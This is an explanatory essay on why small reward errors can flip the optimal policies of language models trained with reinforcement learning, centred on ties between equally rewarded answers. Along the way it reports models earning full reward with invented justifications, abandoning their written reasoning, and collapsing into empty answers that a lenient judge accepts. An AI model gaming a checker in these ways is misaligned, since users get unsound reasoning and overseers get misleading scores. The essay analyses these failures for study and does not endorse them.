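# Equally Good Actions, Noisy Rewards and Unstable Policies: What Entropy Regularization Does and Does Not Fix

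## What is a reward-to-policy map, and what would it mean for it to be stable?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models use it late in training. The model writes many answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The designer chooses only the reward, and optimization turns it into behaviour. The reward-to-policy map is the rule that pairs each reward function with a best behaviour, or policy, for it. Roughly, the map is stable if two nearly identical rewards always lead to nearly identical behaviour.

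*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) addresses this question for language models with theorems about when the reward-to-policy map is continuous and when it jumps. Xu argues that many familiar failures, such as inventing justifications and ignoring instructions, arise when several behaviours earn the same top reward and the reward is noisy or incomplete.

### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the room's temperature. An *action* is an available move, here turning the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number that depends on the state and the action, and for a thermostat it would be higher the nearer the room is to 70°F. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert's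 thermostat starts with a random policy and, after many trials, learns to turn the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and off otherwise.

Rewards arrive over time, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later ones count toward the total. A reward that comes t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the total, and with γ = 1 it adds the full 1.

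The immediate reward is a poor guide to a good choice, because an action also decides which state comes next. The *Q-value* of an action takes this into account. It is the expected total reward from taking the action now and acting optimally ever after:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the average, over possible next states s′, of the highest Q-value available in s′)

The equation defines Q-values in terms of later Q-values, and for γ below 1 it has exactly one solution for each reward function R. The best actions in a state are those with the highest Q-value, and a policy is optimal when, in every state, it gives all its probability to best actions. If each state has a single best action, there is only one optimal policy. If two or more actions in a state share the highest Q-value (a *tie*), any division of probability among them is optimal.

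### How writing text fits

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this process in the usual reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added at the end. The model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to each possible next token given any text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36.

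The reward is zero at every token except the last. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program then compares the final answer with a key, or runs the model's code against tests, and usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. A token in the middle of an answer gets no reward, but with γ = 1 its Q-value is 1 if some continuation still leads to a rewarded answer, and 0 if none does.

A coarser view, which Lambert describes as standard for training on human feedback, is to treat the complete answer as one action. The problem then has a single step (a "bandit" problem), and the Q-value of an answer is its reward.

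The choice between these views matters because of the discount factor. Xu's theorems assume γ below 1, as does most of the theory, but language model training usually sets γ to 1, as Lambert points out and as Lee and Ryu (2025) do in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*. Two correct answers, one of 50 tokens and one of 200, might each earn a reward of 1 at the last token. At γ = 0.99, the short answer is worth about 0.61 from the start and the long one about 0.14, so discounting favors the short one. At γ = 1, both are worth 1 and the answers tie.

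When γ is 1, a policy can always pick an action with the highest Q-value and still never collect a reward. Lee and Ryu give a small example where this happens because the system can put off collecting the reward forever without penalty. It can't happen with text that has a maximum length, because every token brings the end nearer. If the whole answer counts as one action, as in the example below, there is nothing to discount, so Xu's theorems apply unchanged.

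### From a reward to a policy, and how to measure a change

Xu breaks the map into three steps. The reward function determines the Q-values through the equation above. The Q-values determine the set of best actions in each state. Some rule then has to select one policy that takes only those actions.

Moving from Q-values to best actions discards the size of the best action's lead, called the *action gap*. An action that leads by 0.5 and one that leads by 0.0001 both end up as the sole member of the set of best actions. The selection step matters only at ties, where the reward alone does not determine the policy. A reward therefore yields a set of optimal policies, and the map to a single policy exists only once someone has fixed a selection rule. Xu considers rules that pick a single best action and a rule that spreads probability evenly over all the best actions. These rules make the question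 precise, but they don't describe what a training algorithm does.

Stability also needs a yardstick at each end. For rewards, Xu uses the largest difference anywhere: compare the two reward functions at every state and action, and take the biggest gap. Two rewards at distance 0.01 never disagree by more than 0.01 about anything. For policies, the yardstick is the *total variation distance* between the action probabilities p and q that two policies assign in the same state:

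TV(p, q) = ½ × (the sum, over all actions a, of |p(a) − q(a)|)

It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two policies never choose the same action. In between, it is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other.

The map is *continuous* at a given reward if small enough changes in the reward keep the policy as close to the original as we like. *Lipschitz continuity* is a stronger property, which requires a constant L such that the policy never changes by more than L times the change in the reward. With L = 5, a reward error of 0.01 could move at most 5 percentage points of probability.

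Continuity here concerns small changes to the whole reward function, not whether similar texts receive similar rewards. A reward that is always 1 or 0 is no obstacle, because, as Xu notes, every reward function on a finite set of texts counts as continuous. The distance between policies applies to one state at a time, so if the actions are tokens, small differences accumulate. If one model always writes a certain token and another departs from it with probability 0.01 at each step, their distance at any single step is 0.01. Over 200 tokens, the chance of at least one departure is about 87%, so their distributions over complete answers are about 0.87 apart. A guarantee about next tokens can therefore be weak when applied to complete answers.

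### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt asks a mathematics question, and the model can give four answers:

- A: correct, with sound and short reasoning
- B: correct, with sound and long reasoning
- C: correct by a guess, with an invented justification
- D: wrong

A program checks only the final answer, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the best set is {A, B, C}. The table shows what happens when an error of 0.01 is added to the reward of one answer. It gives the new best set and the total variation distance between the old and new policies under two rules. One rule divides probability evenly among the best answers, and the other picks the best answer that comes first in the alphabet.

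| Error of 0.01 on | Rewards of A, B, C, D | Best set | Move, even division | Move, first in alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 1, 1, 0 | A, B, C | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1.01, 1, 1, 0 | A | 2/3 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1.01, 1, 0 | B | 2/3 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 1.01, 0 | C | 2/3 | 1 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 0.01 | A, B, C | 0 | 0 |

We can check one entry directly. Even division gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each, and with the error on B, all the probability is on B. The differences are 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and half their sum is 2/3.

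An error of 0.0001 would produce the same distances, so no constant L can work here. The error on D is harmless because D's reward was far below the highest. The other rows are so sensitive because of ties. If the program had given B and C a reward of only 0.9, A would have stayed the only best answer in every row.

Every policy in the table still earns exactly 1 under the original reward, so somebody who cares only about the score would call this stable. Xu grants that this is the right attitude in Go or chess, where the moves are a means to winning. With a language model, the text itself is the product, so a user who used to get a short proof and now gets a fabricated one has lost something that the score does not measure.

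### Noise, omission and chance

Three different things can make a trained model behave in ways its designer did not intend, and people tend to call all of them "noisy" or "unstable" training.

*Reward noise* is error in the reward relative to the rule that the designer meant to apply. It is common, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the usual reasons: software tests check only some cases, labels contain mistakes, and language models used as judges are erratic and open to exploitation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit it cites, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one. A checker errs by rejecting a correct answer (a false negative) or accepting a wrong one (a false positive).

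A single wrong verdict changes the reward by a full point, from 1 to 0 or the reverse, so the 0.01 in the example makes sense only as an average. A checker that wrongly rejects one in a hundred answers of types A and C, and none of type B, puts B ahead by 0.01 in expected reward. Suppose instead that a checker rejects 10% of all correct answers and accepts 5% of all wrong ones, regardless of how they look. The expected reward is then 0.90 for each of A, B and C and 0.05 for the wrong answer, so A, B and C are still tied. Gupta and Joshi call such errors random, and contrast them with systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Only systematic errors can separate A, B and C in expected reward.

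An *incomplete reward*, by contrast, can be free of error. The program in the example does exactly what its designer told it to do, and C still earns full marks. *ContextRL* (2026) gives a real example from a physics question about magnets, in which the model chose the correct option after wrongly describing two south poles facing each other as an attraction. A checker that sees only final answers gives that response full reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer early. After RLVR training of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of task, that dependence was close to zero in 18 of them. This is weaker evidence than catching the model in a fabrication, since some of these tasks may need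 no written reasoning, but it does mean that the reward had not made the model rely on its reasoning in those tasks.

Xu writes the reward that the designer wants as the training reward plus a missing part. If the missing part subtracts 0.5 for an invented justification, the full rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The full reward then differs from the training reward by 0.5, which is fifty times the noise in the table. Even a very stable map would offer little protection against an omission, because stability only limits how much the policy changes in response to small errors.

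Whether a flaw in the reward counts as noise or incompleteness depends on how one defines the intended reward. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designer wants to reward sound reasoning, then a checker that accepts a right answer with faulty working has made an error, a false positive. Here, noise means a departure from the rule the designer set, and incompleteness means the gap between that rule and what the designer wants.

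*Training randomness* can lead two runs with the same reward to different policies, even when the reward has no fault. The algorithm samples answers at random, groups prompts into random batches and uses these samples to estimate how to adjust the model. Gupta and Joshi's collected results include a setup in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems with a plain yes or no. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

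The reward-to-policy map includes none of this, because it describes only where perfect optimization would end up. Xu acknowledges that the analysis leaves out the dynamics of training, but suggests that the randomness of training acts through the same ties and so contributes to the variation between runs. That is plausible, because rewards of exactly 1, 1, 1 and 0 don't determine whether a run settles on A, B or C. But it makes experiments harder to interpret. If a researcher alters a reward slightly, retrains once and gets a very different model, the change in reward may be the cause, or a second run with the old reward might have differed just as much.

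## Why can the best policy jump when the values barely move?

Even if training has no randomness and always finds an optimal policy, an error of 0.01 in one reward could move all the probability from one answer to another in the example with four answers, while the highest available reward rises only from 1 to 1.01. The same is true of problems with many steps. Q-values change smoothly with the reward, and a given error can move them only by a limited amount. The jump happens when the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value.

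### How far an error can move the Q-values

Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, that never differ by more than ε, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be their Q-values. Let D be the largest difference between Q₁ and Q₂ over all states and actions. Xu bounds D as follows.

1. Write out the definition of the Q-value for both rewards and subtract. The difference Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a) equals the difference in immediate reward, plus γ times the average difference between the highest Q-values in the next state.
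2. The difference in immediate reward is at most ε.
3. The highest of several numbers cannot move further than the number that moves most. The highest Q-values in any next state therefore differ by at most D, and so does their average.
4. No difference between Q₁ and Q₂ can then exceed ε + γD. Since D is the largest of these differences, D ≤ ε + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, the total discounted effect of making the same error at every step forever. It equals 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. No smaller factor would work, because adding ε to every reward raises every Q-value by exactly ε/(1 − γ). That particular error doesn't change the ranking of actions, though, because it raises all their values equally.

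Xu takes this result from Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), whose *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* uses the Q-values of solved tasks to speed up learning on similar new ones. Their version also allows the probabilities of the next states to differ between tasks. They also prove a local form, in which each state and action has its own limit, equal to the reward error at that point plus γ times the average, over next states, of the largest limit for any action there.

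The local form is more useful for language models. With verifiable rewards, the reward can be wrong only at the last token, so the error in the Q-value of a token k steps before the end is at most γ^k × ε, which is never more than ε. This limit also holds at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, where ε/(1 − γ) would be infinite. An error of 0.01 in the final reward moves the Q-value of any token by at most 0.01, however long the answer is. If every token had its own reward and error, the limit at γ = 1 would be ε times the number of tokens still to come.

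### What can enter the best set, and what can drop out

Suppose an action's Q-value is g below that of the best action. An error of ε can raise the lower value by at most ε/(1 − γ) and reduce the higher one by the same amount, so the gap can shrink by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If g is larger than that, the action remains worse. In the one-step example, the wrong answer D is 1 below the best, so no error below 0.5 can make it a best answer.

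This is a simple case of the *maximum theorem*, which Claude Berge proved in 1959. The theorem applies when someone picks the best option from a fixed set and each option's value depends continuously on some outside condition. The set must be *compact*, as every finite set is. A slight change in the condition then changes the highest value only slightly. There is always at least one best option, and the set of best options is *upper hemicontinuous*. For a finite set of actions, upper hemicontinuity means that a small enough change in the reward cannot make an inferior action best.

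*Lower hemicontinuity* would also guarantee that every action that is already best stays best after any small enough change. Berge's theorem does not guarantee lower hemicontinuity, which fails at ties. If an error favours B even slightly, answers A and C drop out of the best set. A small change can therefore remove actions from the best set, but it cannot add actions that were not already in it.

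These facts are much older than reinforcement learning for language models. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, credit an early study in control theory with showing that the optimal value is continuous and that the sets of optimal actions converge in a weaker sense. Xu adds an account of what this weaker convergence means for the policy.

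If a state has only one best action, there is no tie for a small reward error to break. Xu proves that the policy is continuous at a reward if every state has a single best action, both for that reward and for all rewards close to it. If the numbers of states and actions are also finite, as they are for text of limited length, the policy does not change at all as long as 2ε/(1 − γ) is below g, the smallest action gap in any state. With one-step rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, errors below 0.05 have no effect on the policy. An error of exactly 0.05 can make A and B tie, and a larger error can give B all the probability.

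On a finite problem, an exactly optimal policy stays constant over a whole region of rewards, then changes completely at the border where two actions tie. Xu's description of the stable case, in which adjusting the reward leads to "minor, predictable changes in text generation", is therefore not quite right for such policies. A single best action gives little protection if its lead is tiny. In the one-step case, with a lead of 0.0001, the policy can change once the reward error reaches 0.00005.

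### Building a reward that tips a tie

In a one-step problem, you can break a tie by adding ε to the reward of one tied answer. With many steps, changing one reward also changes the Q-values in the states that lead to it, which could change the best action in those states. Xu avoids this by first choosing the Q-values and then finding a reward that produces them.

Let R₀ be the original reward and Q₀ its Q-values. Suppose m actions tie in a state s₀, and let b be one of them.

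1. Raise the Q-value of b in s₀ by ε and leave every other Q-value alone. Call the result Q′. (Xu's proof also covers infinite sets of states and actions, where the increase has to fade out smoothly around b.)
2. Turn the definition of the Q-value around, so that it gives the reward: R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the average, over next states s′, of the highest Q-value in s′). Put Q′ into the right-hand side and call the resulting reward R′. Each reward function has exactly one set of Q-values, so the Q-values of R′ must be Q′.
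3. Compare R′ with R₀. The term Q(s, a) has changed by at most ε. The highest Q-value in the next state has also changed by at most ε, and it counts with weight γ. The two rewards therefore differ by at most ε + γε = ε(1 + γ).
4. Under R′, b leads each of the other tied actions by exactly ε, and it still leads all the inferior ones. It is the only best action in s₀, for every ε above zero.

The bound in step 3 is slightly looser than necessary. Both terms can only increase, and the formula subtracts one from the other, so the changes partly cancel and the rewards never differ by more than ε. With either bound, the difference goes to zero as ε does, while b remains the only best action.

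A two-step version of the example shows what the inversion does. The model first writes an opening token, which earns no reward, and then answers A, B, C or D, with γ = 0.9. The opening token has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. To raise B's Q-value to 1.01 while keeping the opening token's at 0.9, we set B's reward to 1.01 and the opening token's reward to 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.01 = −0.009. This small penalty cancels the value that B's increase would otherwise add to the opening token. No reward has changed by more than 0.01, but B is now the only best answer.

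Xu then measures the jump for a policy that divides its probability evenly among the best actions. Before the change, each of the m tied actions has probability 1/m. Afterwards, b has probability 1. It has gained 1 − 1/m, and the other m − 1 actions have lost 1/m each, so the total variation distance is

½ × [(1 − 1/m) + (m − 1) × 1/m] = (m − 1)/m

The distance is 1/2 for two tied actions, 2/3 for three and 0.99 for a hundred, regardless of ε. For a policy that always picks a single action, Xu uses the same construction to favour another tied action, which makes the distance 1.

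### Why no selection rule avoids the jump

Xu's proofs cover these two kinds of rule, but the same construction shows that no other rule for handling tied answers would do better. This includes rules that divide the probability among tied answers according to their clarity and rules that prefer answers the model already tended to give.

No rule that always plays an optimal action can be continuous at a tie. If m actions tie for best, their probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them has probability 1/m or less. When we use the construction to favour that action by a tiny ε, it becomes the only best action, and the rule must give it probability 1. Its probability therefore rises by at least 1 − 1/m, however small ε is.

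The table shows this for answers A, B and C, with four ways of dividing the probability among them at the tie. It gives the total variation distance between the policies before and after a tiny error favours one answer. This distance is 1 minus the probability that answer had at the tie.

| Probabilities of A, B, C at the tie | Error favours A | Error favours B | Error favours C |
|---|---|---|---|
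| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing probability evenly among the tied actions gives the smallest worst-case jump. But every row has the same average jump, 2/3, and with m tied actions the average is 1 − 1/m. So if the error is equally likely to favour any of the tied actions, the choice of rule doesn't affect the expected jump. A rule that makes the jump smaller under one error makes it larger under another.

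The best policy can jump even when there is no tie for the rule to break. The rewards 1, 1.01, 1, 0 and the rewards 1, 1, 1.01, 0 differ by at most 0.01 for any answer, and each list has a single best answer. The best policy always answers B for the first list and C for the second, so the distance between the two policies is 1. The same holds if we replace 0.01 with any smaller positive number.

Errors that lower A, B and C equally leave them tied, but random errors are enough to separate them. If the errors are independent draws from a bell curve, however narrow, two of them will practically never be equal, and one answer will come out ahead.

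How much this matters in practice depends on how common ties and near-ties are. The proof assumes only that the rule never plays an inferior action. Entropy regularization breaks this assumption by leaving some probability on slightly worse actions, which makes a continuous policy possible.

### What the jump costs in measured reward

Suppose the noisy reward differs from the original by at most ε, and take a policy that is optimal for the noisy reward. How much worse can it score on the original reward than a policy that is optimal for the original?

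Consider first any single policy, scored with both rewards. It behaves the same either way, and only the scoring differs, by at most ε at the first step, γε at the next, γ²ε at the one after, and so on. The two totals are therefore within ε/(1 − γ) of each other. Lecarpentier and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for any fixed policy. The rest takes three steps:

1. Under the noisy reward, the noisy-optimal policy scores at least as high as the original-optimal one.
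2. Rescoring the noisy-optimal policy with the original reward lowers its total by at most ε/(1 − γ).
3. Rescoring the original-optimal policy raises its total by at most ε/(1 − γ).

The noisy-optimal policy thus loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Model approximation* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes on control, derives the same bound and extends it to errors in the next-state probabilities.

Deriving this result through the Q-values gives a much weaker bound. A companion chapter, *Upper bounds on policy loss*, shows that a policy that acts on Q-values with an error of up to α loses at most 2α/(1 − γ). A reward error of ε can cause a Q-value error of ε/(1 − γ), so the combined bound is 2ε/(1 − γ)². Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01. The highest possible discounted total is then 100. The direct bound is 2, or 2% of that total, while the combined bound is 200, which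 is more than any policy could lose. The combined bound is looser because it allows for any error in the Q-values, including errors that no small change in the reward could produce.

In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), Singh and Yee proved that small errors in estimated values cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance, as long as γ is not too close to 1. Their bound slightly improves on a result from a 1987 textbook by Bertsekas. They describe the loss as about twice the approximation error per time step. Their proof lets the policy break ties arbitrarily, so the guarantee holds whichever tie-breaking rule is used, even though that rule can greatly affect behaviour.

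The direct bound cannot be improved in general. For example, an agent may have to choose between two loops, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and one that gives 1 − 2ε. If noise lowers the better loop's reward by ε and raises the other's by ε, the two rewards become equal. A policy that is optimal for the noisy reward may then choose the worse loop and lose 2ε at every step, for a total discounted loss of 2ε/(1 − γ).

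At an exact tie, small errors usually don't reduce the original reward that the policy earns. By upper hemicontinuity, if ε is small enough, every action that is best under the noisy reward was already best under the original one, so the new policy is optimal for both. This is why the policy loses no original reward when it jumps in the four-answer example.

For a language model trained with γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the two scores for an answer differ by at most ε, so the loss is at most 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02 per answer, however long the answer is.

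### When does the jump matter?

If people care only about the score, as in chess or Go, the jump in policy hardly matters. Much of control theory takes this view. Zhou and colleagues, for example, define robustness by the performance lost when a policy designed for an approximate model runs on the real system. By that definition, a policy that switches from sound proofs to invented ones is still robust if it earns the same reward.

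Experiments with video games also show that a policy can keep changing without lowering its score. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied DQN, a system that estimates Q-values with a neural network and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. On Atari games, a single training update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners, asked informally how many updates such a change would take, gave a median guess of 1,000. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. These changes could even be useful, because they led the system to try a wider range of actions. In many games, it learned well without the random moves that normally serve this purpose.

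These changes come from small shifts in the estimated Q-values as the network learns, not from noise in the reward, which stayed the same throughout. With a training method that widens action gaps, the preferred action changed much less often, as one would expect if many of the gaps were small. Exact ties explain little of the switching, since most switches were not between equivalent actions and adding redundant actions made little difference. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that during training, shifts in the value estimates change the policy, which in turn changes the value estimates, a feedback loop that the reward-to-policy map does not have.

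Someone who cares only about results should still check that total reward measures them well. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in total reward "need not always correspond to the intuitive notion" of nearly succeeding at a task. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, with γ = 0.9. From the start, the goal is worth 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Now suppose a faulty reward also gives 0.001 for every step spent standing still. Standing still forever is worth 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, so the best policy under the faulty reward is to stand still. The robot then never reaches the goal, yet its loss under the original reward is about 0.005, well within the guaranteed limit of 0.02.

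The jump can matter a great deal for a language model, because its text is the product. But the total variation distance between the old and new policies limits how much the jump can change any quality that the reward leaves out, such as the soundness of an answer's reasoning. If the score for that quality differs by at most w between any two answers, and the policy moves by a total variation distance TV, the average score changes by at most w × TV.

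Suppose readers would score A and B at 1 and C, with its invented justification, at 0.5. At the tie, dividing probability evenly among the three gives an average score of (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. A tiny error in favour of C lowers this to 0.5, a drop of 1/3, which is exactly the limit of 0.5 × 2/3. An equally small error in favour of A or B raises the average to 1. Whether readers gain or lose therefore depends on which action the error favours. The original reward is 1 in all three cases, so the training score doesn't show the difference.

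The jump also limits what developers can learn from testing. A developer might test a model thoroughly, correct a small flaw in the reward and train again from the same starting point. If the old reward had ties, the new model can earn the same score and still behave differently on every prompt where a tie was broken. The developer could then infer little about the new model's reasoning or tone from the earlier tests, and would need to repeat them.

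## Are ties between best actions rare accidents or the normal case?

There is a strong argument that exact ties hardly matter. Two rewards picked at random from the numbers between 0 and 1 have zero chance of being exactly equal. The same holds for any finite problem with many states and steps, as long as the competing actions have different consequences. A theorem about ties would then describe a case that practically never arises.

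*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) contains the proof. A policy's total reward is the sum, over all states, of the state's reward times the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. Two policies with different expected visits earn the same total only if the rewards satisfy a particular linear equation. The rewards that satisfy it form a flat slice of the space of all rewards, and the slice has no volume, just as a line has no area. A finite problem has only finitely many policies that pick a single action in each state, so all the slices together still have no volume. A reward drawn from any continuous distribution therefore has probability 0 of falling on any of them.

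The argument does not apply to actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. This condition is explicit in the proof in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Text is not affected, because different tokens always produce different texts.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove a companion result for a fixed reward and a random environment. Unless the reward is the same in every state, almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. This result threatens Xu's argument less. Adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. Environments with any transition probability of 0 fill no volume in the space of environments, so the theorem would still hold if all of them had ties.

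### Where ties lie in the space of rewards

With two answers, the possible rewards form a plane, with the reward for A on one axis and the reward for B on the other. A is best on one side of the diagonal, B is best on the other, and they tie on the diagonal. With four answers, the space has four dimensions. The regions where A is best and where B is best meet along a three-dimensional boundary, and the regions for A, B and C all meet along a two-dimensional one. The rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0 from the earlier example are a point on that two-dimensional boundary.

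*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) describes the same geometry for problems with many steps. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action would do better when followed by that same policy. For a fixed policy, total reward is a linear function of the individual rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality. The rewards that make a given policy optimal therefore form a region with finitely many flat sides. Batra traces such regions to a 1966 paper by Smallwood.

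Ties occur only on the boundaries of these regions. To show this, Batra takes a reward with ties, chooses any optimal policy that takes a single action in each state, and adds ε to the reward of every action that policy takes. The policy receives the bonus at every step, and a single departure from it loses ε, so it becomes the only optimal policy. The tied reward is therefore on the boundary of every such policy's region. If ten texts each have two tied next tokens, 2^10 = 1,024 of these regions meet at one point, and an arbitrarily small bonus can select any of them.

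### Why answer checks produce ties

Ties between best actions are almost unavoidable when the reward can take only two values. A program that checks answers, for example, usually gives 1 or 0. With four possible answers, there are 16 ways to assign these values, and only 4 of them have a single best answer. With ten answers, only 10 of the 1,024 assignments do, so about 99% have a tie. Nobody designs a reward by drawing it from a continuous distribution, which would give ties probability zero.

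Xu makes a similar point about language, arguing that the requirement of a single best action is "often violated in language generation" because several words can be equally valid continuations. However, two words that a reader finds equally good tie only if they have exactly the same Q-value. Checking only the final answer produces this equality because it ignores everything else in the text.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a system writes three letters, each A, B, C or D. It earns 1 for ACD, BDC, CAB or DBA and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, all four first letters have a Q-value of 1, because each can begin a rewarded sequence. After an initial A, only C can still lead to a reward, so there is no tie for the second letter. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q-values by trial and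 error, settled on ACD. A method that He and colleagues propose settled on BDC, which is also optimal, when it always took the action with the highest estimate.

Longer texts can have far more ties, because an action's Q-value is calculated as if every later action were the best available. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake halfway through a solution but has enough room left to correct it, the mistaken token still has a Q-value of 1, the same as the correct one. With a generous length limit, almost any token ties with almost any other until the model is running out of space or gives its final answer.

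Responses with and without written reasoning can also tie. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) describes a model trained to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers and rewarded only for its final answer. Within a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only terse answers. A correct answer earned the same reward either way, so the reward did nothing to preserve the reasoning. The tie does not explain why the model moved toward short answers rather than long ones.

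### Near-ties are enough

Even without exact ties, noise in the reward can change which action is best. A reward error of ε can shrink an action gap by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), so the best action can change only in states where the gap is no larger than that.

Pokou's *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a modern form of this, the Boundary Stability Theorem. If Q-values are wrong by at most e, the best action can change only in states where the action gap is at most 2e. Reward noise of at most ε shifts Q-values by at most ε/(1 − γ), so it can change the best action only where the gap is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

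Pokou's boundaries divide the states of one problem, not the space of rewards. In inventory control, for example, the boundary might be the stock level below which a shop should reorder. If Q-values vary smoothly with the stock level, the gap is small near the boundary and larger further away, so a little noise shifts the reordering point slightly without changing most decisions. The inequality also applies to text, but noise may not have such a limited effect there, because texts don't lie along a smooth scale and ties can occur at any point in an answer.

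Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, use the same factor of two to study environments that change over time. They track the smallest action gap in any state, but note that in a very large problem this gap may come from a state that doesn't affect the objective. They therefore count only states that matter, such as those the system visits. A language model would need the same restriction, because a near-tie almost certainly occurs somewhere among all possible texts.

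The table shows how large a gap must be to withstand an error of 0.01 when each reward lies between 0 and 1. If the gap is at or below that size, the error may be able to change the best action.

| Setting | Threshold for the action gap | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.02 | 1 |
| A reward at every step forever, γ = 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 |
| A reward at every step forever, γ = 0.99 | 2 | 100 |
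| A reward at each of 200 tokens, γ = 1 | 4 | 200 |
| A reward only at the last of 200 tokens, γ = 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

The threshold is 2% of the highest total in every row, but action gaps don't necessarily grow with the total. Suppose one action earns a full extra point now, and the two actions then lead to different states of equal value. The gap is 1, which is safe at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is below the threshold of 2, so small errors in all the later rewards could together outweigh the extra point. (If both actions led to the same next state, the later errors would affect them equally and cancel out.)

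Near-ties also weaken the original objection, even if we accept its assumptions. If the rewards for N answers are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance that the best two are within 0.02 of each other is 1 − 0.98^N. This is about 8% for four answers and 87% for a hundred. An exact tie still has probability zero, but with many candidate answers, errors of 0.01 in the rewards can usually change which answer ranks first.

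### When only the final answer earns a reward

The last row of the table describes the usual case in RLVR. Only complete answers earn a reward, so an error of ε in that reward changes each token's Q-value by at most ε, and the threshold stays at 2ε however long the text is.

An exact 0/1 check also leaves no near-ties, because any two tokens either tie exactly or differ by a full point. Errors below 0.5 therefore can't make a token that rules out a correct answer look best, but they can decide which token is chosen among those that still lead to a correct answer.

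This protection depends on ε being the largest error on any answer, not the average. If a checker always accepts one particular wrong answer, its error on that answer is 1, and the wrong answer ties with the correct ones. That can happen even if the checker is right 99.9% of the time overall.

### Why shaping keeps ties and a length penalty breaks them

Designers sometimes add rewards along the way to make learning faster. In *potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might estimate how much progress the system has made. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

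γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, these extras cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, because each later state's potential is added when the system arrives and, after discounting, subtracted when it leaves. The Q-values in a state s therefore change by −Φ(s) for every action, which leaves all ties and action gaps unchanged. Batra proves the closely related fact that every action ties in every state exactly when the rewards have this form.

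For text with γ = 1, the potential has to be zero once the answer is complete. Suppose a designer encourages written working by adding 0.1 for each step. Under potential-based shaping, an answer with five steps would gain 0.5 along the way and lose 0.5 at the last token, so it would still tie with an answer that has no steps.

Other changes besides shaping also preserve ties. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies a wider class of changes that keep the set of best actions the same. For example, reducing the reward for the wrong answer D from 0 to −1 widens D's gap but leaves A, B and C tied.

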